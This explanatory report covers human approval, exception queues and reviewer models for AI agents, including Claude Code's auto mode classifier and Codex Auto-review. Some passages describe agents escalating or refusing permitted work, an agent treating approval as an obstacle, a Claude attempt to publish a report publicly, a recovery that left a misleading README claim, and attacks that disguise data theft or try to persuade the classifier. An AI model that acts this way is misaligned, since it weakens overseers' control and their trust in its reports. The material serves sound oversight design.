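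To be independent, the second approver should consult the evidence separately and decide before seeing the first approver's verdict. For the bank details, one person could phone the supplier while the other compares the email with earlier correspondence. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody who benefits from the output should approve it. Shared evidence can also undermine independence. OWASP warns that tests provide no independent assurance if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

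Agents have also made it less clear who counts as the second person. GitHub's original rule assumed that one developer wrote the code and another approved it. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has looked at it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public projects on GitHub and found that, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person to examine the change was the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. An organisation that wants two people to check a change should probably count the person who requested it as its author.

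Two-person approval also makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee who wants to redirect a payment needs an accomplice. This may justify it for changes to bank details even if the second person catches few extra mistakes, but it is a poor reason to put two people on every routine invoice.

### Learning how the system fails

An organisation that has just introduced an AI system doesn't know which mistakes the system will make. Supporters of approval argue that reviewing everything early on is the quickest way to find out and to fix causes as well as individual errors. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI code review was improving because "the human in the loop is actually tweaking the instructions". About a quarter of the developers who answered the survey's questions on AI review had used human feedback this way or seen others do it.

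Corrections can be more informative than approvals. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting its dates or customer filter. The approval rate is 100%, yet if the organisation released those queries automatically, it would repeat the same error every time. The gate should therefore record what reviewers change.

Jarmak would use such records to extend automatic release to one class of action at a time. Hundreds of successful service restarts, for example, are not evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords. The organisation must reconsider automatic release whenever the model or prompt changes, and irreversible actions with wide effects always need approval.

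Rare failures take a long time to rule out. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 clean cases. If the company changes bank details twice a day, it would need 150 working days, or about seven months, to collect them, and the vendor may well have updated the model by then.

This is a strong argument for reviewing everything at the start and after major changes, but a weaker one for doing so permanently. Once the organisation knows the common failures, it could keep learning from a random sample at much lower cost. The case for permanent approval has to depend on what people know and who is responsible.

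### Missing knowledge and responsibility

People may know things that are absent from the input. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could not resolve some ambiguities, because the request lacks the necessary information. Suppose a delivery arrived damaged and the purchasing manager agreed by phone to pay half. The invoice matches the order, so the assistant, which has no record of the call, prepares the full payment.

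The approver has to know the work well enough to spot mistakes, and an accounts clerk might not. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed one fault in an email product but would have disrupted how everyone normally viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change was merged into the main code. Somebody who knew the product well could have caught the problem sooner, but having people involved did not guarantee this.

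Organisations can also record more of this knowledge. If purchasing staff log the dispute, an ordinary rule can hold the invoice. The argument from missing knowledge is therefore strongest where records are poor or the facts are new.

The argument from responsibility is that someone should be able to explain a decision and correct it. According to OWASP, a developer who says "the AI wrote it" is still responsible. Jarmak adds that responsibility belongs only with people who have the authority, information, tools and time to change the outcome. Someone who must approve a payment every ten seconds takes the blame for errors they cannot prevent.

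A person can approve work without understanding it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers said that authors had more often been unable to explain or justify a change since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 26% said this happened less often. Legal liability aside, an owner who can't explain the work will probably struggle to repair it.

### Does approval block progress?

Critics say human review now prevents organisations from benefiting from fast AI. The software company StrongDM, which Newman and colleagues cite as an extreme case, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Open-source projects, by contrast, seem to have moved towards more human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the level for human-written changes. The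 figures don't measure how careful the reviews were.

Supporters' main reply is that only consequential outputs need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) assesses each action by reversibility and possible harm, the two tests behind risk tiers. Fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a similar scheme, in which searches need no approval, recoverable actions such as editing a file only trigger a notification, and a person must approve deleting data, sending money or publishing something.

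This narrower position is much easier to defend, but it depends on what counts as consequential. If every payment counts, the company's one reviewer would have to approve 400 a day, far more than one person can handle. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists only high-value transactions. A threshold of $10,000 might leave a manageable number, but a wrong payment of $900 would go out unless something else caught it. The guide treats sending an email as recoverable, yet an email that promises a customer a refund may commit the company as soon as it arrives. Defra's rule about running commands, taken literally, would stop a coding agent at almost every step.

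Supporters also disagree about whether a type of action that users always accept should still need approval. The guide suggests considering automatic approval for any such action. Jarmak would never allow this for irreversible actions with wide effects. Reviewers may accept every request because the action is safe or because they have stopped checking, so Jarmak's rule seems wiser for something like a change of bank details.

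## The case for sending people only the exceptions

Supporters of review by exception want routine runs to finish automatically so that people can focus on the runs flagged as doubtful or important. For example, the system sends a payment without human review if it matches its order, but holds it for a person if it fails a check. A reviewer who sees only doubtful payments has a reason to look closely at each one.

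With review by exception, payments go through unless something stops them, so a broken check could let them all through. The company should therefore treat a check that didn't run as failed.

Heavy users of coding agents seem to move towards reviewing only the exceptions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. As users gained experience, they gave it more autonomy but did not step in much more often. These figures reflect what experienced users prefer and do not measure how many errors they let through.

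### What makes a run an exception

A run can become an exception for at least seven reasons. In the payment company, they might look like this:

| Reason | Example | Who or what deals with it first |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | The connection to the ledger drops halfway through a run. | Software tries again, then alerts an engineer. |
| Missing or conflicting input | The invoice is in dollars and the order is in euros. | The buyer or the supplier |
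| Low confidence | A faint scan could show $1,100 or $7,100. | An accounts clerk, who reads the original |
| Broken policy rule | The payment would exceed the supplier's monthly limit. | Someone with authority to exceed the limit |
| Unfamiliar case | A supplier that has always billed monthly sends a quarterly invoice. | Someone who knows the contract |
| High impact, whatever the confidence | A payment of $250,000 matches its order perfectly. | A senior approver |
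| Request for a human | A supplier answers an automatic message by asking to speak to somebody. | The employee who handles that supplier |

Who can resolve a stop depends on its cause. An accounts clerk may be able to settle a blurred amount by reading the original, but does not have the authority to exceed a spending limit.

The theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording whether a missing value is absent, illegible, ambiguous or not applicable. If the system stores all four as a blank field, the reviewer has to work out again whether to request a clearer copy, ask the supplier a question or do nothing.

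The person who started the work can sometimes resolve a conflict without a reviewer. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose agent can ask the customer about a conflict before acting, for example when the customer gives two incompatible instructions or the company's records contradict what the customer wants. The system also adds a check just before the agent changes a company record, because errors there are costly or hard to reverse.

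Organisations need separate signals for low confidence and for unfamiliar cases. In one COSO example, a legal team used AI to find contract clauses. Accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes, so the team sent low-confidence faxes to people. In another, a system estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense, and staff discovered the gap only in a month-end comparison. The system's confidence may have been high, since it was following a pattern that had worked before. The team added an alert for changes in billing patterns.

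An agent can also ask for human input itself. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude submits receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude recognises that it lacks details of the cap and any other rules that might apply, so it might ask for permission to look up the company's expense policy before trying again. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests that Claude responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show that Claude stops at the right moments.

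### When the fault began in the agent's plan

An agent's error message may describe only the last thing that went wrong. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and found 36 types of exception. They grouped these by the part of the agent or its surroundings that fails, such as its goal, memory or tools, and recorded when each type arises. An agent that tries to book a room with a three-night minimum for a two-night trip has made a planning error, but the problem may appear only when the booking fails.

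SHIELDA is their proposed framework for handling such exceptions. It divides the response into three decisions:

- what to do about the failed step, such as retrying it, asking a question or calling a person
- what to do with the rest of the run: continue, skip the step or abort
- how to repair anything the run has already changed, for example by restoring an earlier state.

Ordinary software often responds to a failure only by trying again. The three-part scheme also covers what the failed run left behind, and the framework also searches the agent's earlier reasoning for a cause. If its repairs fail, the framework passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup system.

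Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on AutoPR, an agent that prepares code changes. They asked it to add a user as a reviewer and note the request in the project's README file. The agent planned to do this by editing a protected file that controls the project's automation, and GitHub refused the change. Retrying would have failed every time. The logs linked the refused file to the agent's plan, so the next attempt included an instruction to leave such files alone. GitHub accepted the resulting change.

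The paper counts this as a successful recovery, but the user was fictitious. The agent wrote a text file asking the user for a review and changed the README to say that a review had been requested. The original failure was obvious, but the recovery left a misleading statement in the project. An automatic repair can therefore turn an exception into an unnoticed error unless there is a check that it achieved the original purpose.

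The evidence for the framework is also thin. Zhou and colleagues tested one scenario, which they designed to cause this kind of failure, and analysed logs by hand to simulate part of the system. Their list of exceptions is more useful at this stage, because an organisation can use it to look for failures that its own rules don't cover.

### One exception from start to finish

Suppose a packaging supplier sends the payment company an invoice for $6,450 against an order for $5,950. The assistant matches the two and prepares the payment. A fixed rule holds any invoice that differs from its order by more than 2%, and this one differs by about 8%.

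The payment system first suspends the run and saves its state, as it would at an approval gate. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalated run resumes only when the higher authority responds. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), a guide to building business processes with an agent toolkit, warns that a high-risk case cannot finish after an interruption unless its state was saved.

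Next, the system assigns a severity. The disputed sum is $500, the supplier is a regular one and the payment is due on Friday, so the case is moderately urgent. It would be much more serious if 30 invoices had failed the same comparison that afternoon. COSO advises looking for patterns in exceptions that suggest a fault in the model or the system's design. With 30 failures, the company should stop similar payments and look for the cause before anyone reviews the invoices individually.

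The system then has to assign a reviewer. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used AI-based accounting software. When the software suggested different categories for an uncertain transaction, accountants still tended to follow it. According to Stanford's business school, where Choi works, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, but junior staff were more likely to accept even outputs the system had flagged as uncertain.

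A flag may therefore achieve little if the person who receives it lacks the experience to question the output. For this invoice, the company needs a reviewer who understands delivery terms. The reviewer should also be independent of the purchase, which rules out the buyer who placed the order. Software that picks reviewers needs checking too. COSO gives the example of audit papers that went to a junior employee.

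The case file contains the evidence that any approval needs and explains why the run stopped. In *Raven* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, the report on a suspended step covers the task, the verdict, the missing condition, the evidence, the work that is waiting and the deadline. Here the missing condition is an order that authorises the extra $500.

The reviewer opens the invoice and finds that the $500 is for express delivery, while the order says standard delivery is included. Lonkar would let a reviewer confirm the output, correct it, abstain or escalate. Abstaining matters because a reviewer who has to choose between yes and no will sometimes guess. The supplier may have added the charge without permission, or the buyer may have asked for faster delivery. The reviewer cannot tell which from the file, so the case has to go to someone else.

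### When the first reviewer cannot decide

Jarmak recommends naming the owner of each decision and defining the escalation route before the system goes live. The right person depends on what the first reviewer lacks:

- If facts are missing, the case goes to whoever is likely to have them, such as the purchasing manager.
- If the reviewer lacks authority, it goes to someone with a higher approval limit, such as the financial controller.
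- If the rule itself is unclear, it goes to the owner of the control, here the accounts payable manager.

The financial controller knows no more about this delivery than the reviewer does, so sending every difficult case to the most senior person, though simpler, would not always help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when a junior AI agent should hand work to a senior one, finds that it should do so more readily when the senior agent is reliable, mistakes have serious consequences and asking is easy. The same reasoning applies to people, so a company that makes staff fill in a long form before escalating a case encourages them to guess.

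In this example, the purchasing manager finds an email in which the buyer accepted the charge, and confirms this in the case file. The reviewer then approves the payment. If nobody had replied by Friday, the payment would have stayed on hold, and the accounts payable manager would have had to decide whether to tell the supplier about the delay.

In *Raven*, after a step is suspended, the system can continue, abandon the work or make a new plan. In this case, the payment system checks that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime, then continues from the saved state.

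The company also looks for similar charges and finds two earlier invoices with delivery fees that no buyer had agreed to. Both fees were under 2% of the order, so the system had released the payments automatically. The company has to recover the fees, which it can do by deducting them from the supplier's next invoice.

Finally, the company uses the case to improve its rules. Buyers now record delivery upgrades on the order, which prevents needless exceptions. The payment system now compares delivery charges separately from the price of the goods, which catches errors it used to miss. A team that looks only for ways to shorten the queue would probably make only the first change.

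*ESCROW* (2026) describes a system that analyses an agent's failed runs and turns the findings into edits to its written procedures. If the agent escalated or refused a task that the policy gave it a way to finish, the edit encourages it to try every permitted route and escalate only what is left. This could remove many unnecessary interruptions, but a long series of such edits might discourage the agent from asking when it should. The edits therefore need the same testing and approval as any other change to a prompt.

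### When a review is worth its cost

A payment over a policy limit goes to a person without any calculation. For runs that are merely doubtful, the company has to decide how much doubt is enough. The answer depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the run is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong run takes effect.
- *d* is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops.
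- *c* is the cost of one review.

If the company releases the run without a review, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person reviews the run, the company pays *c*, and the reviewer still misses a share (1 − *d*) of the errors. The expected cost is then *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is the cheaper option when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Human review is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates that cost by multiplying the review time by the reviewer's hourly pay. A 6-minute review at $50 an hour costs $5. If a wrong payment costs the company $200 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 5 ÷ (200 × 0.7), or about 3.6%.

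For a payment where an error would cost $20,000, the break-even chance of error falls to about 0.036%, or one in 2,800. Few AI outputs are that certain, so the company should send such payments to a person almost regardless of the assistant's confidence. The table of exceptions therefore lists high impact as a separate reason.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for the simpler case in which the human reviewer is always right. In that case, the break-even point for the $200 payment would be 2.5% instead of 3.6%. A less reliable reviewer makes each review less valuable, so a review is justified only when there is more doubt about the payment.

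The formula also assumes that a reviewer never introduces an error into a correct payment. Lonkar lists unnecessary changes to correct outputs among the results an organisation should measure. Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes one correct payment in 1,000, and each mistake causes the same $20,000 loss. That adds about $20 to the expected cost of each review, which is more than the cost of the reviewer's time, and raises the break-even point from 0.036% to about 0.18%. Most such payments would still go to a person.

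The same problem is a reason to leave routine work alone. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) considers reviewers who replace the AI's answer with their own. Handing them a group of cases improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the AI on that group. If the AI is right on 99% of routine invoices, a clerk who processes them from scratch and is right 97% of the time will make the results worse. The same clerk could help a lot with invoices that the AI gets wrong a quarter of the time.

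Two runs with the same chance of error and the same possible loss may still deserve different priorities. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an organisation should also consider whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. A clerk can resolve a blurred amount by opening the original, but is unlikely to notice that goods arrived damaged if nobody recorded it. In the formula, *d* is high for the blurred amount and close to zero for the unrecorded damage, so that problem should go to the warehouse instead.

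The company could leave the decision to the AI model, but models differ widely in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, along with information about how accurate each prediction was likely to be. They then asked each model whether to act on its answer or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the likely accuracy was about 53%. GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, escalated half the time when it was 91%. A company that switched between these models without changing anything else could send people far more or far fewer exceptions.

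When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Training a small Qwen model on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, although this fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy information. None of the eight models tested is among today's leading models. Still, an ordinary program can do this multiplication without error, so there is little reason to ask a language model to do it. Estimating *p* is harder, because a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right.

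### COSO's example of automatic posting

COSO applies the idea to an agent that reconciles accounts by matching entries across two sets of records. The agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue with enough context for a person to review it.

The company has to test a threshold on matches whose correct answers it already knows. Lonkar recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another. If staff keep adjusting it until the second set also looks good, they have only found a number that suits those cases. Establishing a low error rate takes many cases, as with the test for duplicates. To rule out an error rate of one wrong posting in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,000 postings without an error, and more if many came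 from the same supplier.

An average error rate can hide the effect of lowering the threshold. Suppose the company tests its agent on 10,000 past matches. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would post 9,000 matches, 9 of them wrongly (0.1%). With a threshold of 0.90, it would post 9,500, 39 of them wrongly (0.4%). But the additional 500 postings contain 30 errors, a rate of 6%. If an error costs $200 and the other figures are as before, that rate is well above the 3.6% break-even point, so those 500 matches should still go to a person.

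COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which an organisation gradually automates too much. Each small reduction in the posting threshold is easy to justify because it shortens the review queue immediately and barely changes the overall error rate. COSO therefore requires several parties to approve any change to the threshold. They should ask for the error rate among the newly automated matches as well as the overall rate.

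The company must also log the evidence for the change, sample postings afterwards and keep watching for changes in the model's behaviour. The sample will be most informative if it concentrates on matches with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, which people used to check. A general sample of 100 postings would include only about five of them.

Sometimes no threshold works. A high one may send people more cases than they can review, while a lower one lets through too many errors. Lonkar argues that the system then does not qualify for automatic processing, and that the organisation must not relax its limits after seeing the test results, though a company under deadline pressure may be tempted to do so.

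### Flagging 60 of the 400 payments

Suppose the payment company's rules and signals flag 60 of its 400 daily payments, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The other 44 are false alarms. The company releases the remaining 340 payments automatically, including 4 wrong ones. The *flag rate*, the share of all runs sent to the exception queue, is 15%.

The flags make the reviewer's time much more productive. A random selection of 60 payments would include about three wrong ones, or one in 20, while more than one in four payments in the exception queue is wrong.

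But the reviewer can miss errors in the queue. If the reviewer catches 70% of the 16 wrong payments there, about 5 go out. Together with the 4 that nobody saw, about 9 wrong payments leave the company each day. If people reviewed all 400 payments with the same catch rate, about 6 would leave. Reviewing everything would take 40 hours a day and reviewing the exceptions takes 6, so the company would spend 34 extra hours a day to stop about three more errors.

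If the average error loses $200, reviewing the 340 released payments as well would cost $1,700 a day and prevent about $560 in losses. The extra reviews would save more than they cost only if the average loss exceeded about $600. The company should therefore check that its flags also catch payments where a mistake would be expensive, even if the assistant's confidence in them seems high.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) calculates the share of runs with errors that escape screening by multiplying the share of runs that are wrong by the share of wrong runs that the screen misses. Here that is 5% × 20%, or 1% of all runs, which is the 4 payments a day. The company can reduce this number by improving either the assistant or the flags. If a better prompt halved the assistant's errors and the flags worked as well as before, 2 wrong payments a day would escape.

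The error rate in this calculation has to come from real work. A test set in which half the invoices are deliberately faulty can measure how well the flags detect those faults, but not how often faults occur. The company also needs to check a sample of the payments it releases, because errors that the flags miss never reach the exception queue. With 4 errors among the 340 payments released each day, a person who carefully checked 20 of the payments would find an error about once every four days. These checks would take another 2 hours a day, and the reviewer has only 5 hours for the 60 exceptions, which already need 6.

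## The case for a second model as the routine reviewer

A reviewer model could cover the payment company's daily shortfall of 3 review hours. If it correctly settled 30 of the 60 exceptions, the human reviewer would spend 3 hours on the other 30 and have 2 hours left for the daily sample of released payments.

Supporters of this view would give software nearly all the routine checking, while people would write the rules the reviewer model applies and decide the cases it cannot settle. Supporters argue that software, unlike a person, does not get tired of checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives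 them more to disagree with.

Another argument is that the agent doing the work should not decide what it may do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate reviewer called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) points out that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should go ahead, and developers can test and improve it separately from the agent.

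Figures for 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI illustrate how a second model can reduce interruptions. Codex carried out 9,280 of the actions within a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, so they needed no approval. Auto-review, the second model, approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of the denied cases, and the other 3 reached a person. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody.

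### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in March 2026. In August it became the default for individual and team plans, while enterprise customers still had to choose it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, including Enterprise, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor (from version 2.1.283). Administrators can turn it off, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

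When Claude proposes an action, Claude Code broadly follows this order:

1. It applies any fixed rules that the user or organisation has set to allow an action, block it or ask a person. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets Claude run any Python program.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most files in its working folder without further review.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most commands and network requests.

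Some deletions are too dangerous for this process. If Claude tries to delete the user's whole home folder, a person at the terminal has two minutes to approve the command before Claude Code denies it.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has proposed, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages that Claude has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the original design, gives two reasons for withholding these. Claude might otherwise talk the classifier into approving something, and an attacker could plant instructions for the classifier in a web page.

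Without this material, the classifier has no way to determine whether Claude looked up a name or invented it, for example when Claude proposes cancelling "job abc123". But when Anthropic tried including the material, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, though it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

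The classifier has to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script does. A request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise Claude to delete a batch of them from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In the original design, this judgement had two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reasoned through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more of the dangerous actions through.

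Most of the default blocks are "soft", so a user can override them by asking for the exact action. They cover releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and merging a pull request that no human has approved. The last block lets a company have a model approve individual actions while a person still approves the finished result.

Auto mode is designed never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets outside the organisation's trusted systems. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

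Even this protection depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, anyone who writes a new list of absolute blocks without including the defaults removes the built-in rule against exfiltration. The vendor can also change the defaults. The original defaults blocked changes that Claude sent straight to a project's main branch, but the current ones normally allow them. A customer that relied on the old rule would need its own protection for that branch.

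### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes when the person approves the action they were asked about. Customers cannot change these thresholds.

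Repeated blocks may mean that an attacker has hijacked the agent or that the agent keeps trying to do something the user would not want. More often, according to Anthropic, the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. For example, it may be blocking uploads to the company's own storage service because nobody has listed that service as trusted.

Claude Code has nobody to ask during an unattended run, so the original design ended the run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not happen but Claude keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work over a false alarm, but the run may finish with an important step missing. Suppose an agent has to correct a supplier's address and then send a letter. If the classifier blocks the correction, the agent could still send the letter to the old address.

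A company should therefore treat an unattended run in which an action was blocked as an exception, even if the run appears to have finished. Claude Code can call another program whenever the classifier denies an action, and the company could use this to add the run to its exception queue. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, which is the safer choice.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

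Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because a deletion the user asked for is not unexpected.

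Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Some people deliberately use manual approval for dangerous work, like the Gusto engineer who checks every action on live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore have offered more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed them. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode gives Claude more time to do damage. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

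Comparing only flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 24 end in serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although both modes are equally safe. This could happen if the systems also flag dangerous attempts that the classifier has blocked. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor the share flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule it out.

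The grading model can also make mistakes. If it misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is. A stronger study would assign similar users to each mode at random, count harm in all their sessions and have people check a sample of the grades.

The comparison is still useful because it covers real work and points in the same direction as a controlled experiment, in which the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. Together, the two results make it plausible that auto mode is safer than the way most people click through prompts. They provide much less evidence about how it compares with careful review. In its account of the original design, Anthropic concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

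Many users were not doing even routine checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission requests. For those users, a reviewer model adds a check that was missing.

Willison (2026), a software developer responding to the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests do not make behaviour safe but asks for more independent confirmation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported an outside stress test in April, soon after the preview appeared. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop attacks in which the harmful command looks like ordinary preparation. For example, a software package might tell the agent to download files before running its tests, using a tool that secretly steals data.

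### AI review of code

A classifier like the one in auto mode allows or blocks an action, while an AI code reviewer comments on possible faults in a proposed change and usually leaves the decision to a person.

Early review tools often received only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer at OpenAI that can search the whole project and run code. It can find, for example, that a harmless-looking change breaks a function in another file. In their tests, this access helped the model catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. They also argue that reviewing can take less work than writing, because writing a correct change may take a long search, while one well-chosen check can show that a change is wrong.

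Developers soon ignore a reviewer that comments on everything. The OpenAI team therefore estimates the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment about a possible crash has a 60% chance of being right and, if right, would save $500. Checking it costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20 in wasted work and lost trust. The comment is worth $300 − $10 − $8 = $282. A comment on a spelling mistake might have a 95% chance of being right but save only $2. Its value is about −$9, so the reviewer should leave it out.

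OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some real faults in return for fewer false alarms. This trade-off makes sense when a person also reads the code. If a company removes that person but keeps the tool, it should reconsider the trade-off, because nobody else will be looking for the faults the tool misses.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex. These rates suggest that many comments were useful but do not prove they were right, since an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

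Evidence from public projects is less encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI or other automated tools had reviewed, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed.

Good reviewing can lower the merge rate, because a good reviewer should stop bad changes. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also examined the comments on 98 pull requests that had only automated review and that developers closed without merging. They used keywords, with some manual checking, to find comments about important matters such as crashes, security and performance. In 60.2% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments were about such matters.

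This suggests a lot of noise, but it doesn't show that the noise caused developers to abandon the work. Chowdhury and colleagues did not report the same measure for merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Projects may also have left the less promising changes to automated tools. The largest contributor to the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, so the result does not describe language models alone. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend using automated reviewers for narrow checks, such as security vulnerabilities, and requiring human approval before a merge.

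The difference from OpenAI's results may come from the tools, the projects or the measures. A company considering an AI reviewer could learn more by having its own developers judge a few hundred of the reviewer's comments.

### Comparing answers from two models

A company can give two independent AI models the same task and compare their answers, instead of showing one model's work to the other. COSO calls this *multi-model validation* and suggests it as a way to detect inconsistency, bias and drift (a gradual change in a system's performance). A model's answer can also be compared with that of an ordinary program that calculates what the answer should be.

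In the payment company, models from two vendors could each read an invoice without access to the other's answer. A program would compare the amounts, invoice numbers and bank accounts, and hold the payment if any differed. This prevents a plausible first answer from influencing the reviewer, as it may in ordinary review.

If each model misreads one invoice in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree on about 2% of invoices, or 8 of the 400 each day. A person would need 48 minutes to resolve these. Both models would misread the same invoice about once in 10,000, or once every 25 working days, and the company would still notice unless they gave the same wrong answer. Models that tend to make the same mistakes would agree on a wrong answer more often.

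The two models can also agree on a fraudulent invoice, because both may correctly read the fraudster's account number. To detect the fraud, the company needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a call to the phone number it already has for the supplier.

### The work that people still do

People first have to write auto mode's rules, most of them in ordinary language. Anthropic recommends describing the company's systems as one would to a new engineer. The description should name the code repositories and storage services that the company trusts and those that hold sensitive data. Vague entries will cause false alarms or let through actions that should be blocked. A separate command has an AI model check for ambiguous or redundant rules.

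An organisation must also decide who may change the rules. In auto mode, a developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's soft blocks. A fixed rule in the organisation's central settings cannot be overridden, so absolute prohibitions belong there. COSO recommends that two people control any change to the logic of a monitoring system.

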